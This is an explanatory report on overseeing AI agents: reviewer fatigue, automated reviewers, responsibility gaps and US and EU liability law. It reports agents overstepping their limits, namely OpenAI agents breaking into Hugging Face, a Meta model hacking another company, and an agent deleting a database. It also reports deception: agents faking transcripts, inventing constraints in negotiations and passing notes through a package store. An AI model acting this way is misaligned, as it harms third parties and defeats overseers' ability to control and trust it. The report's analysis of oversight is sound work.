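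One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could be a sign of adaptation, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

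A study of lost skill would have to last months or years. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) improves on surveys by observing experienced developers as they supervise agents on their own coding tasks, but its sessions last only 90 minutes. A firm with many clerks could run a better test by planting errors in all its reviewers' work at the start and end of a year. During that year, a randomly chosen half of the reviewers would process invoices by hand one day a week.

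### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that put a high-risk AI system on the market to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override, reverse or stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every action.

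Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so the payments agent is probably exempt. If the same builder sold an agent that screens job applicants, Article 14 would apply to that agent. Under the 2026 changes, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for products.

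Gardhouse and colleagues think these rules suit agents badly because agents are meant to work largely without people. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks specify what overseers must do but barely address whether they can do it. Awareness of the risks may also do little to reduce automation bias. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way, but knowing of the incidents evidently did not make them careful.

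### Asking fewer questions

If people cannot pay attention to 1,000 requests a day, a firm can try to ask them less often.

One way to keep up is to have the clerk approve a plan instead of each step. She might spend ten minutes on a proposal to pay this week's invoices, leaving out two disputed ones. But the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. If the clerk approves the plan on Monday and the agent reads a forged notice about a supplier's bank account on Tuesday, her approval gives no protection. The software would have to compare each step with the plan and send any that differ back to her. In a study of 48 people described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), participants preferred checkpoints during the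 task to a single confirmation at the end. This doesn't show whether checkpoints help people catch more errors.

Another way is to ask the reviewer only about actions that are hard to undo. Suppose that 50 of the day's 1,000 actions are large payments or payments to new accounts, and that they contain four of the day's five errors. The clerk can spend four minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. She will also find an error in about one request in 12 instead of one in 200, which should help her stay attentive.

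Oversight then depends on the list of actions that need approval. Changing a supplier's bank details looks reversible, but it can misdirect every later payment. Users may be bad at writing such lists. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants' own rules blocked fewer of the agent's unauthorised actions than either approval of each action or an automated reviewer did. People also widen their rules to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their own 18 interviews and survey of 115 practitioners that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

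### Sampling and rotation

A firm can also review a random sample of payments after the fact. This is a poor way to catch isolated mistakes. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, a daily sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including one, and by then the money has gone. But if a bad update raises the error rate to 5%, the same sample has a 92% chance of including an error on the first day. Sampling works even better when firms pool their results. If each of the 1,000 firms checks one payment a day and reports the result to the builder, a fault that affects 5% of payments everywhere will show up about 50 times on the first day, provided the reviewers recognise it.

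Rotating reviewers addresses fatigue. If no reviewer handled more than 50 requests a day, 1,000 requests would take 20 people an hour and 40 minutes each. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's test, their catch rate might rise from 5% to 17%, so even fresh reviewers would miss most errors. Rotation helps more once the firm has cut the number of requests and each reviewer understands what she is approving.

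Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, as airport security does with images of weapons in luggage X-rays. Planted errors show whether the reviewer is still paying attention and, if there are enough of them, keep her expecting errors. The firm must make sure nobody pays the planted invoices. Staff may resent the practice, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the results to judge their performance.

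### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer does not get tired. In August 2026, Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The reviewer lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Anthropic gave this reviewer the same dangerous commands it gave the 1,053 testers, and the reviewer blocked 89% of those commands. The published figures also show how the reviewer's results overlapped with the testers'.

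| | Automated reviewer blocked the command | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester checking what the automated reviewer had allowed would have stopped six more commands out of 116, or 5%. If the two had made mistakes independently, the tester would have stopped about 16. The commands that the automated reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so adding an inattentive person to an automated reviewer helps very little.

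Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors the automated reviewer, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users presumably chose which type of review to use, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks, and an AI model graded the harm.

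The larger worry is that a reviewer built on a similar model may miss the same errors as the agent, because models tend to share mistakes and to grade similar models generously. When Anthropic first described its reviewer, it was a Claude model checking other Claude models. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into approving something, but this does not help with errors that both models learned to overlook in training.

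The 89% figure is weak evidence about such blind spots, because the agent had not produced those commands. An earlier test used 52 overreaching actions that agents had attempted in real use at Anthropic, and the reviewer let 17% through. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some code does not give permission to overwrite its history. Even this test measures shared blind spots poorly, because it included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it would miss any error that everyone overlooked.

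The automated reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, which is a tolerable rate. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says the automated reviewer is arguably worse than manual review for someone who already checks every action carefully.

Some of the most useful checks on a payments agent don't need a language model. An ordinary program can hold any payment whose account number differs from the one in the supplier's record. Fatigue and forged letters don't affect it, and it shares no training with the agent, but it catches only errors that somebody anticipated. The agent must not be able to change the supplier's record, because a forged account number entered there would pass the check.

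## Why is it hard to say who is to blame for an agent's action?

When every check misses a wrong payment, someone will ask who is to blame. They may want to know who caused the harm, who is morally at fault, who must pay, or who must prevent the next one, and the answers can differ. Suppose a delivery driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and his van hits a shop window. He caused the damage but is not at fault, an insurer pays for the window, and his employer may have to introduce medical checks.

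The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions between causing something, being liable for it, having duties that come with a role, and being able to control one's conduct. Many discussions of computers and responsibility rely on his scheme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. These questions can also have different answers in real incidents. OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue. The Indian Express reports that he told CBS he still fears attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them.

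### One wrong payment

Most philosophical accounts of moral blame share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person must have helped cause the outcome, been able to know that harm might follow, and been free to act differently. A person with that freedom and some influence over events has control.

Suppose a firm's payments agent confuses two suppliers with nearly the same name. It pays $4,000 to the wrong one, which goes bankrupt before the firm can get the money back. There is no fraudster to blame, and each party has an excuse.

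| Party | Its part in the payment | Its excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the model that chose the wrong supplier | No control: it never saw the supplier list and could not stop the payment |
| Application builder | Wrote the instructions for matching invoices to suppliers | No knowledge: it did not know that this customer had two suppliers with similar names |
| Firm | Gave the agent bank credentials and required approval only above $10,000 | No knowledge: it could not inspect the model and predict the error |
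| Clerk | Told the agent to pay the week's invoices | No control: the agent never asked her about this payment |

The agent chose the wrong supplier, so it is part of the cause, but few people would say that it deserves blame.

The clerk's excuse is good, especially if her employer requires her to use the agent. The builder's is weaker, because a company that sells payment software to 1,000 firms can expect some of them to have suppliers with similar names. The firm could have checked its supplier list, and it chose to let the agent pay $4,000 without approval. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss how people who delegate to an agent can be at fault in how they choose, instruct or supervise it. They add that users may struggle to spot a defect and be unable to correct it if they do.

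None of the four knew that this payment would go wrong, but the provider, the builder and the firm all had reason to expect that some payments would. The main philosophical dispute is whether that is enough to blame them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it is not enough. He starts from the idea that a manufacturer normally passes control of a product to its owner by specifying how it will behave. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

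Blame is harder to assign when a machine learns from experience. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. Matthias concludes that neither person had enough control to be fairly blamed. He calls such cases a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of blame.

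In his account, programmers lose control gradually. They can find and correct the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a neural network, the kind of system that underlies today's language models, has no such line, so they have to infer what it has learned by testing it. If a system learns by trial and error while in use, they must even allow some mistakes, because the system learns from them.

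The payments agent fits only part of this argument. Its model normally does not keep learning at the firm, so the provider can test the same weights the firm will use, although the agent's stored notes and the documents it reads still vary. Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines, and that they would be pointless if a human expert had to check each one. But a firm can pay its suppliers without an agent, or have a person check only the riskiest payments, so it has more control than the operator of the Mars vehicle. Matthias is still right that nobody can predict which invoice the model will get wrong.

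### Many hands

In other cases several people had some control, and it is hard to say how much of the blame each deserves. This is called the problem of many hands. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) traces the term to a 1980 article on public officials by Dennis Thompson, whose idea Helen Nissenbaum adapted to computing in 1996.

The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found it hard to blame any one person, though this does not make everyone innocent, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

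When several parties contribute to a harm, each can sometimes truthfully say that doing its own job properly would not have prevented it. Suppose the builder's software should have flagged the two similar names, and the clerk should have phoned the supplier about any flag. The software raised no flag, and the clerk had stopped making such calls weeks earlier. The builder can say that the clerk would have ignored a flag, and the clerk can say that she never received one. If people are to blame only when acting properly would by itself have prevented the harm, neither is to blame for the lost $4,000. It seems fairer to ask whether each did what their role required, which neither did.

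Companies can also make blame harder to assign. Kolt cites research suggesting that some may deliberately spread responsibility across the AI supply chain. He adds that companies that design or run an agent may point to its autonomy to excuse themselves, a version of what Nissenbaum called "blaming the computer."

### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can also fall too quickly on one person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it, even though that person may have had little control over the system.

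One Therac-25 operator could easily have ended up in this position. She testified that the machine gave many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had got used to ignoring them, so she did not notice when the machine was about to give an overdose, a mistake that the machine's designers had made likely.

The clerk could be blamed in the same way if the firm lowers its approval limit. Suppose the $4,000 payment now needs her approval, and it is the sixtieth request she approves that day. The log will show her name beside the payment. In Anthropic's test, reviewers that far into a session approved about 95% of the dangerous commands. If 19 out of 20 people would have approved the payment in her place, her approval is evidence that the job is badly designed and only weak evidence that she was at fault.

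The person closest to an agent's action is sometimes at fault. It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the time to check a payment, enough information to see the error, and the authority to stop it. But when a firm can't find anyone who clearly deserves the blame, it may be tempted to blame whoever is named in the log.

### Why an agent is hard to discipline

If an employee keeps paying the wrong suppliers, the employer can withhold a bonus, watch her more closely or dismiss her. These methods work poorly on AI agents, as Kolt explains.

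Bonuses and penalties depend on self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. A developer might program an agent to care about its own money, but the agent would then have a reason to put itself before the firm, the conflict that incentives are meant to solve. Agents also often do harm because they can't do the task rather than because they are disloyal, and a bonus won't stop a model from confusing two similar names.

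Monitoring is limited in the same way as human review, because agents act quickly and in large numbers. Kolt adds that even experts may be unable to judge some of an agent's work, such as its business decisions. A second AI system can monitor the agent, but it may fail in similar ways. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to act on it.

The firm can switch the agent off, though this is expensive once the business depends on it. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people because people care about money, freedom and reputation. There is no reason to expect an agent to care about these things unless someone has trained it to.

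Developers can use training instead of incentives to shape an agent's behaviour, rewarding some actions and discouraging others. OpenAI, for example, had trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion to be persistent. But the firm that loses $4,000 cannot retrain the provider's model. Penalties can change the agent's behaviour only if they fall on the people and companies that can alter its training, tools or permissions, so it matters which of them is to blame.

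### The case that there is no gap

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing law can largely fill any gap that an agent's autonomy creates. Courts cannot see into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Someone who delegates a decision normally bears the risk of how it turns out, and that risk grows with the discretion she hands over.

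One approach is to look for fault in the decision to deploy the agent, which is made before anything goes wrong. Developers choose how to train the model, builders choose how to connect it to a firm's work, deployers choose its access and safeguards, and users choose how far to rely on it. If the law held nobody responsible for the agent's behaviour, each of them could use the agent's autonomy as an excuse.

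Gervais and Nay also try to show what a deployer can be expected to foresee. In 100 simulated negotiations, AI agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A firm that knows this and still sends an agent to negotiate can hardly claim to be surprised when the agent deceives someone. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because it took place in a controlled setting, and Claude Code designed it, ran it and did the initial evaluation of the results with little human guidance.

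The philosophy paper *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

Others are less confident that there is always someone to hold responsible. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced, but sometimes no identifiable person fills that role for an AI agent.

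Kolt also cites a warning by the philosopher Matthew Oliver that a company might escape liability by controlling its agents less, because agency law, which governs people who act for others, ties liability to control. Gervais and Nay read agency law the opposite way. On moral blame, they have the better case, because a company that gives up control it could have kept has made a choice.

### Where the two sides differ

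The two sides are closer than they appear, and both allow that someone might have to pay without being at fault. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, and that taxes and insurance can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Gervais and Nay accept that gaps can arise when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its decision. They add that criminal punishment suits these cases badly, and that fault will often be too hard to prove, so the law may need other ways to make someone pay.

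Matthias disagrees with Gervais and Nay about what knowing an error rate implies. Matthias says that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not help, because nobody can tell from this when a particular lift will fail. Gervais and Nay say that someone who knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk can be reckless without foreseeing the particular harm.

The firm in the earlier example, whose agent gets about 50 of its 10,000 yearly invoices wrong, cannot predict which ones will be wrong. But it is almost certain that some will be, so the firm cannot claim to be surprised when it happens. Whether it is at fault depends on whether the risk was reasonable. If each error costs $4,000 and a $2,000 check of account numbers would have prevented 40 of the 50, the firm or the builder should have installed the check. But if the firm's clerks used to make 200 errors of the same size,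 and no affordable check would have caught more of the agent's errors, then switching to the agent was sensible, and perhaps nobody is to blame for the remaining 50.

Gervais and Nay are right that there is nearly always a human choice to examine, but examining it will not always turn up someone at fault. A clerk who carelessly pays the wrong supplier can be blamed for it, but an agent can make the same mistake even when everyone behind it took reasonable care, which leaves no careless person to blame. In that narrow sense Matthias's gap is real, though someone must still bear the loss and try to prevent the next one.

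### Two disputes

In 2026 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for Meta, had given the model internet access. The Indian Express reported that Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Even if Meta's account is accurate, the misconfiguration explains only how the model could reach another company, not why it broke in. Meta built the model and hired the contractor. If Meta had agreed to check the test environment itself, or knew that the model might attack whatever it could reach, it shares the fault. If Irregular had promised a sealed environment and Meta had good reason to rely on that, more of the blame falls on Irregular. This looks like a problem of many hands, though with only two companies so far, rather than a responsibility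 gap, because people at one or both companies could have checked the connection. Public statements alone do not show who was supposed to check it.

Both sides had a point in the dispute over PocketOS's deleted database. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the coding agent could reach it, and Railway, PocketOS's host, had made the widest access the easiest choice. The agent's so-called confession did not help divide the blame among the companies.

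Railway later decided to delay deletions. That one change could prevent a similar loss for all its customers, whereas each customer could protect only itself, so the decision does not prove that Railway was the most at fault.

### What evidence would help

| Point in dispute | Useful record | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent was it? | An agent identifier that outsiders can verify | The company affected and the builder |
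| What did it read and do? | A log of its inputs, requests and results | The builder or the firm |
| Who allowed it to act? | Who created each credential, when, and what it permitted | The firm and its software suppliers |
| Had something changed? | The versions of the model, instructions and settings in use at the time | The provider and the builder |
| Did a person really review it? | What the reviewer saw, for how long, and after how many other requests | The firm |
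| Could anyone have foreseen it? | Earlier test results and incident reports | The provider and the builder |

Lawyers at Jones Walker, writing on Mondaq, recommend keeping most of these records. They think a defendant will do better by showing how it limited and supervised the agent than by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

An agent identifier is a label that shows which agent took an action and whom to contact about it. With one, RubyGems might not have had to wait four months to learn who was involved. An identifier needs something hard to forge, such as a digital signature, to be better evidence than the "oai" label on those packages.

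Agents also allow a test that is impossible with a human employee. An investigator can restore the same model, instructions and supplier list, change one thing, and rerun the payment. The test needs many runs because a model's output varies. Suppose the agent pays the wrong supplier in 40 of 100 runs with the builder's original instructions, and in 2 of 100 with clearer ones. The unclear instructions then account for about 95% of the original errors ((40 − 2)/40).

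The builder might respond with its own test, keeping the original instructions but giving the two suppliers clearly different names. If it also gets 2 errors in 100, both results can be correct, because the mistake needed both unclear instructions and a confusing list. Such tests can establish causes, but the parties still have to agree on whose job it was to prevent the confusion before they can decide who was at fault.

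Records can mislead too. Kolt warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Agents can also fake parts of their transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

The company with the most useful log may have the most to lose by disclosing it. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant that controlled the deployment but cannot reconstruct what the system did. A builder would then have less to gain from keeping poor records. The rule would need limits, because detailed payment logs contain bank details and private emails, and a small firm may have good reasons not to store them for years.

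## Who is legally liable today when an agent causes harm?

An injured person can sue the companies and people behind an AI agent, but not the agent itself, because it is not a legal person. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so courts there apply older rules on contracts, carelessness, defective products and computer crime. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, but those rules do not cover most of the losses that a payments agent is likely to cause.

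Some of these routes depend on fault. A defendant is liable for negligence if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it has to pay even if it took reasonable care.

| Route in the United States | What the claimant must prove | Where an agent makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement and a breach of it | Outsiders have no contract with the builder or the model provider |
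| Negligence | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, causation and a recognised loss | Perhaps nobody could foresee the error, and purely financial losses often do not count |
| Product liability | A product, a defect or missing warning, and an injury it caused | Courts have only begun to treat AI software as a product |
| Computer-crime law | Intentional or knowing access without permission | The company may not have known what its agent was doing |
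| Consumer protection law | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Private claimants usually need a financial loss of their own |

### Contracts and agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by a US law firm, points out that this works against companies, because they cannot claim that their software acted outside its orders, as they sometimes can with an employee.

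The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, has a similar effect on contracts. It lets "electronic agents" make binding contracts even if no person reviewed the deal. If a firm's agent orders 500 printer cartridges instead of 50, the firm will probably have to pay for 500, unless the seller knew or should have known the order was a mistake.

Dickinson Wright's summary of the case law, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", is roughly right for contracts but too strong for accidents. Reed and colleagues note that a user's legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks she could foresee and what precautions she took. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning is not normally liable just because she was using the car.

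Treating the program as a tool can leave an injured outsider worse off. An employer generally has to pay for harm a careless employee causes at work, even if the employer was careful. Software is not an employee, so this rule does not automatically apply, and the outsider may have to show that the firm was careless.

Two well-known cases are narrower than they sound. In the first, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal understood it to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself. The tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

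Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. But the decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts. The chatbot had only given bad information, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a technology supplier could also be liable.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software had rejected him for many jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that the company, not its software, was the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. It relied on discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so the ruling is of little help to a supplier whose payment was misdirected.

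### Negligence

Experts who spoke to The Indian Express expect most civil suits over intrusions by AI agents to depend on negligence. A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, a former Federal Trade Commission official said at a congressional panel that Keith reported on.

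Defendants will probably argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors may be unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and each publicised incident makes similar ones easier to foresee.

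The claimant must then show which precaution was missing. No settled standard exists for how much testing or supervision an agent needs, so both sides are likely to argue over industry practice and the cost of extra checks.

When a payments agent causes harm, the largest obstacle to a negligence claim may be that the loss is purely financial. American courts generally refuse negligence damages for financial losses that do not follow from an injury or property damage, unless the parties had a special relationship. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near Los Angeles could not recover in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, however careless the gas company had been. A supplier that loses a large order because an agent paid it late could face the same difficulty.

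### Product liability

A product liability claim can succeed without proof that the maker was careless, but the claimant has to show that the software is a product and that a defect or a missing warning caused the harm.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on whether an AI system is a product. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. It also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

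The ruling could matter more for agents than for chatbots, because a wrong payment or a deleted database is plainly something the software did, whereas a chatbot's maker can argue that a conversation is speech. The claim against Google also suggests how an injured person might sue a model provider that had never dealt with her. However, product liability law also bars claims for purely financial losses, and a preliminary ruling by one trial court does not bind other courts.

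### Hacking without a hacker

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a victim that loses at least $5,000 can sue. Section 502 of California's Penal Code prohibits doing so knowingly. When an agent breaks in on its own initiative, the company running it may not find out for weeks. According to law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program causes an intrusion that no human intended.

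The first appeals court ruling on agents under the federal Act dealt with who accesses a website when an agent visits it for a customer. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts. Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of the accounts while the case continued.

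On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either the federal or the Californian statute. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation. The judges concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

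The ruling concerned only a temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their decision. They did not consider an agent that enters a system nobody asked it to visit.

The decision gives builders some protection, but it may expose their customers. If a payments agent logs in to a supplier's website against the site's terms, the same reasoning suggests that the firm using the agent accessed the site. The decision is less helpful to OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself gave those agents their task and had no customer who could count as the user. But the task was to take a test, and OpenAI had not told the agents to enter Hugging Face, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI had the intent needed for liability.

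### What AB 316 takes away

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company or person sued over harm involving an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The statute does not create a new right to sue, and the claimant still has to prove every part of her claim, whether for negligence or something else. The Indian Express notes that defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility. If a payments agent confuses two suppliers, the builder can't defend itself by saying that the agent made the choice alone, but it can argue that the firm's supplier list was disorganized and that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

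AB 316 removes the defence of blaming the AI, but it may help claimants less where the law requires proof of knowledge. A company accused of knowingly accessing someone else's computer can reply that it did not know. That reply denies part of the claim rather than blaming the AI, so the claimant must still prove that the company knew.

### The suits against OpenAI

This gap is likely to matter in a suit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to. It relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents.

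To show knowledge, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Before the attack, OpenAI's staff did see agents misusing an internal package store to exchange notes, but knowing this is different from knowing that the agents would enter another company's servers. The earlier warnings would fit a negligence claim more easily.

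LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. It told reporters that as far as it knows no AI has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws, but private claimants must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, and LASST will presumably need a similar argument. LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

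State attorneys general can sue without having suffered a loss themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a case about a chatbot, in which Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings.

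On 28 September Uthmeier brought AI agents into his case against OpenAI when he asked a state court in Highlands County to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that the request cites the Hugging Face attack and the intrusion into an Australian government health system. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request but no decision on it. The court may question whether these incidents, which happened during internal tests, are relevant to a claim about how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT.

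On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a suit that is more directly about agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

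Bonta alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about safety and let its agents enter other people's systems. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Under that claim, he can argue that the danger to the public outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, without having to show that OpenAI intended any particular break-in.

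The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. With two named defendants, 80 incidents would come to $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would come to $3.5 million for that attack alone. If the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could be far higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order changing how it tests models would probably matter more than a penalty of $400,000 or $3.5 million.

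OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That reply could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes the danger harder to call unforeseeable. When IBTimes UK reported on the case in November, no court had ruled on either claim.

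### Federal inquiries and bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include careless data security or exaggerated safety claims. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Such an investigation can end without charges and does not by itself compensate anyone.

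On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, it would expose companies that build agents, and businesses that run them, to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. This would address the problem of intent that makes current law hard to use. In November the act was still a bill.

The AI LEAD Act, a broader federal bill from 2025, would make developers liable for harm caused by their AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, deployers could also be liable, but only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A firm that simply switched on a payments agent would meet neither condition.

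### The new European rules on products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 that didn't make clear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

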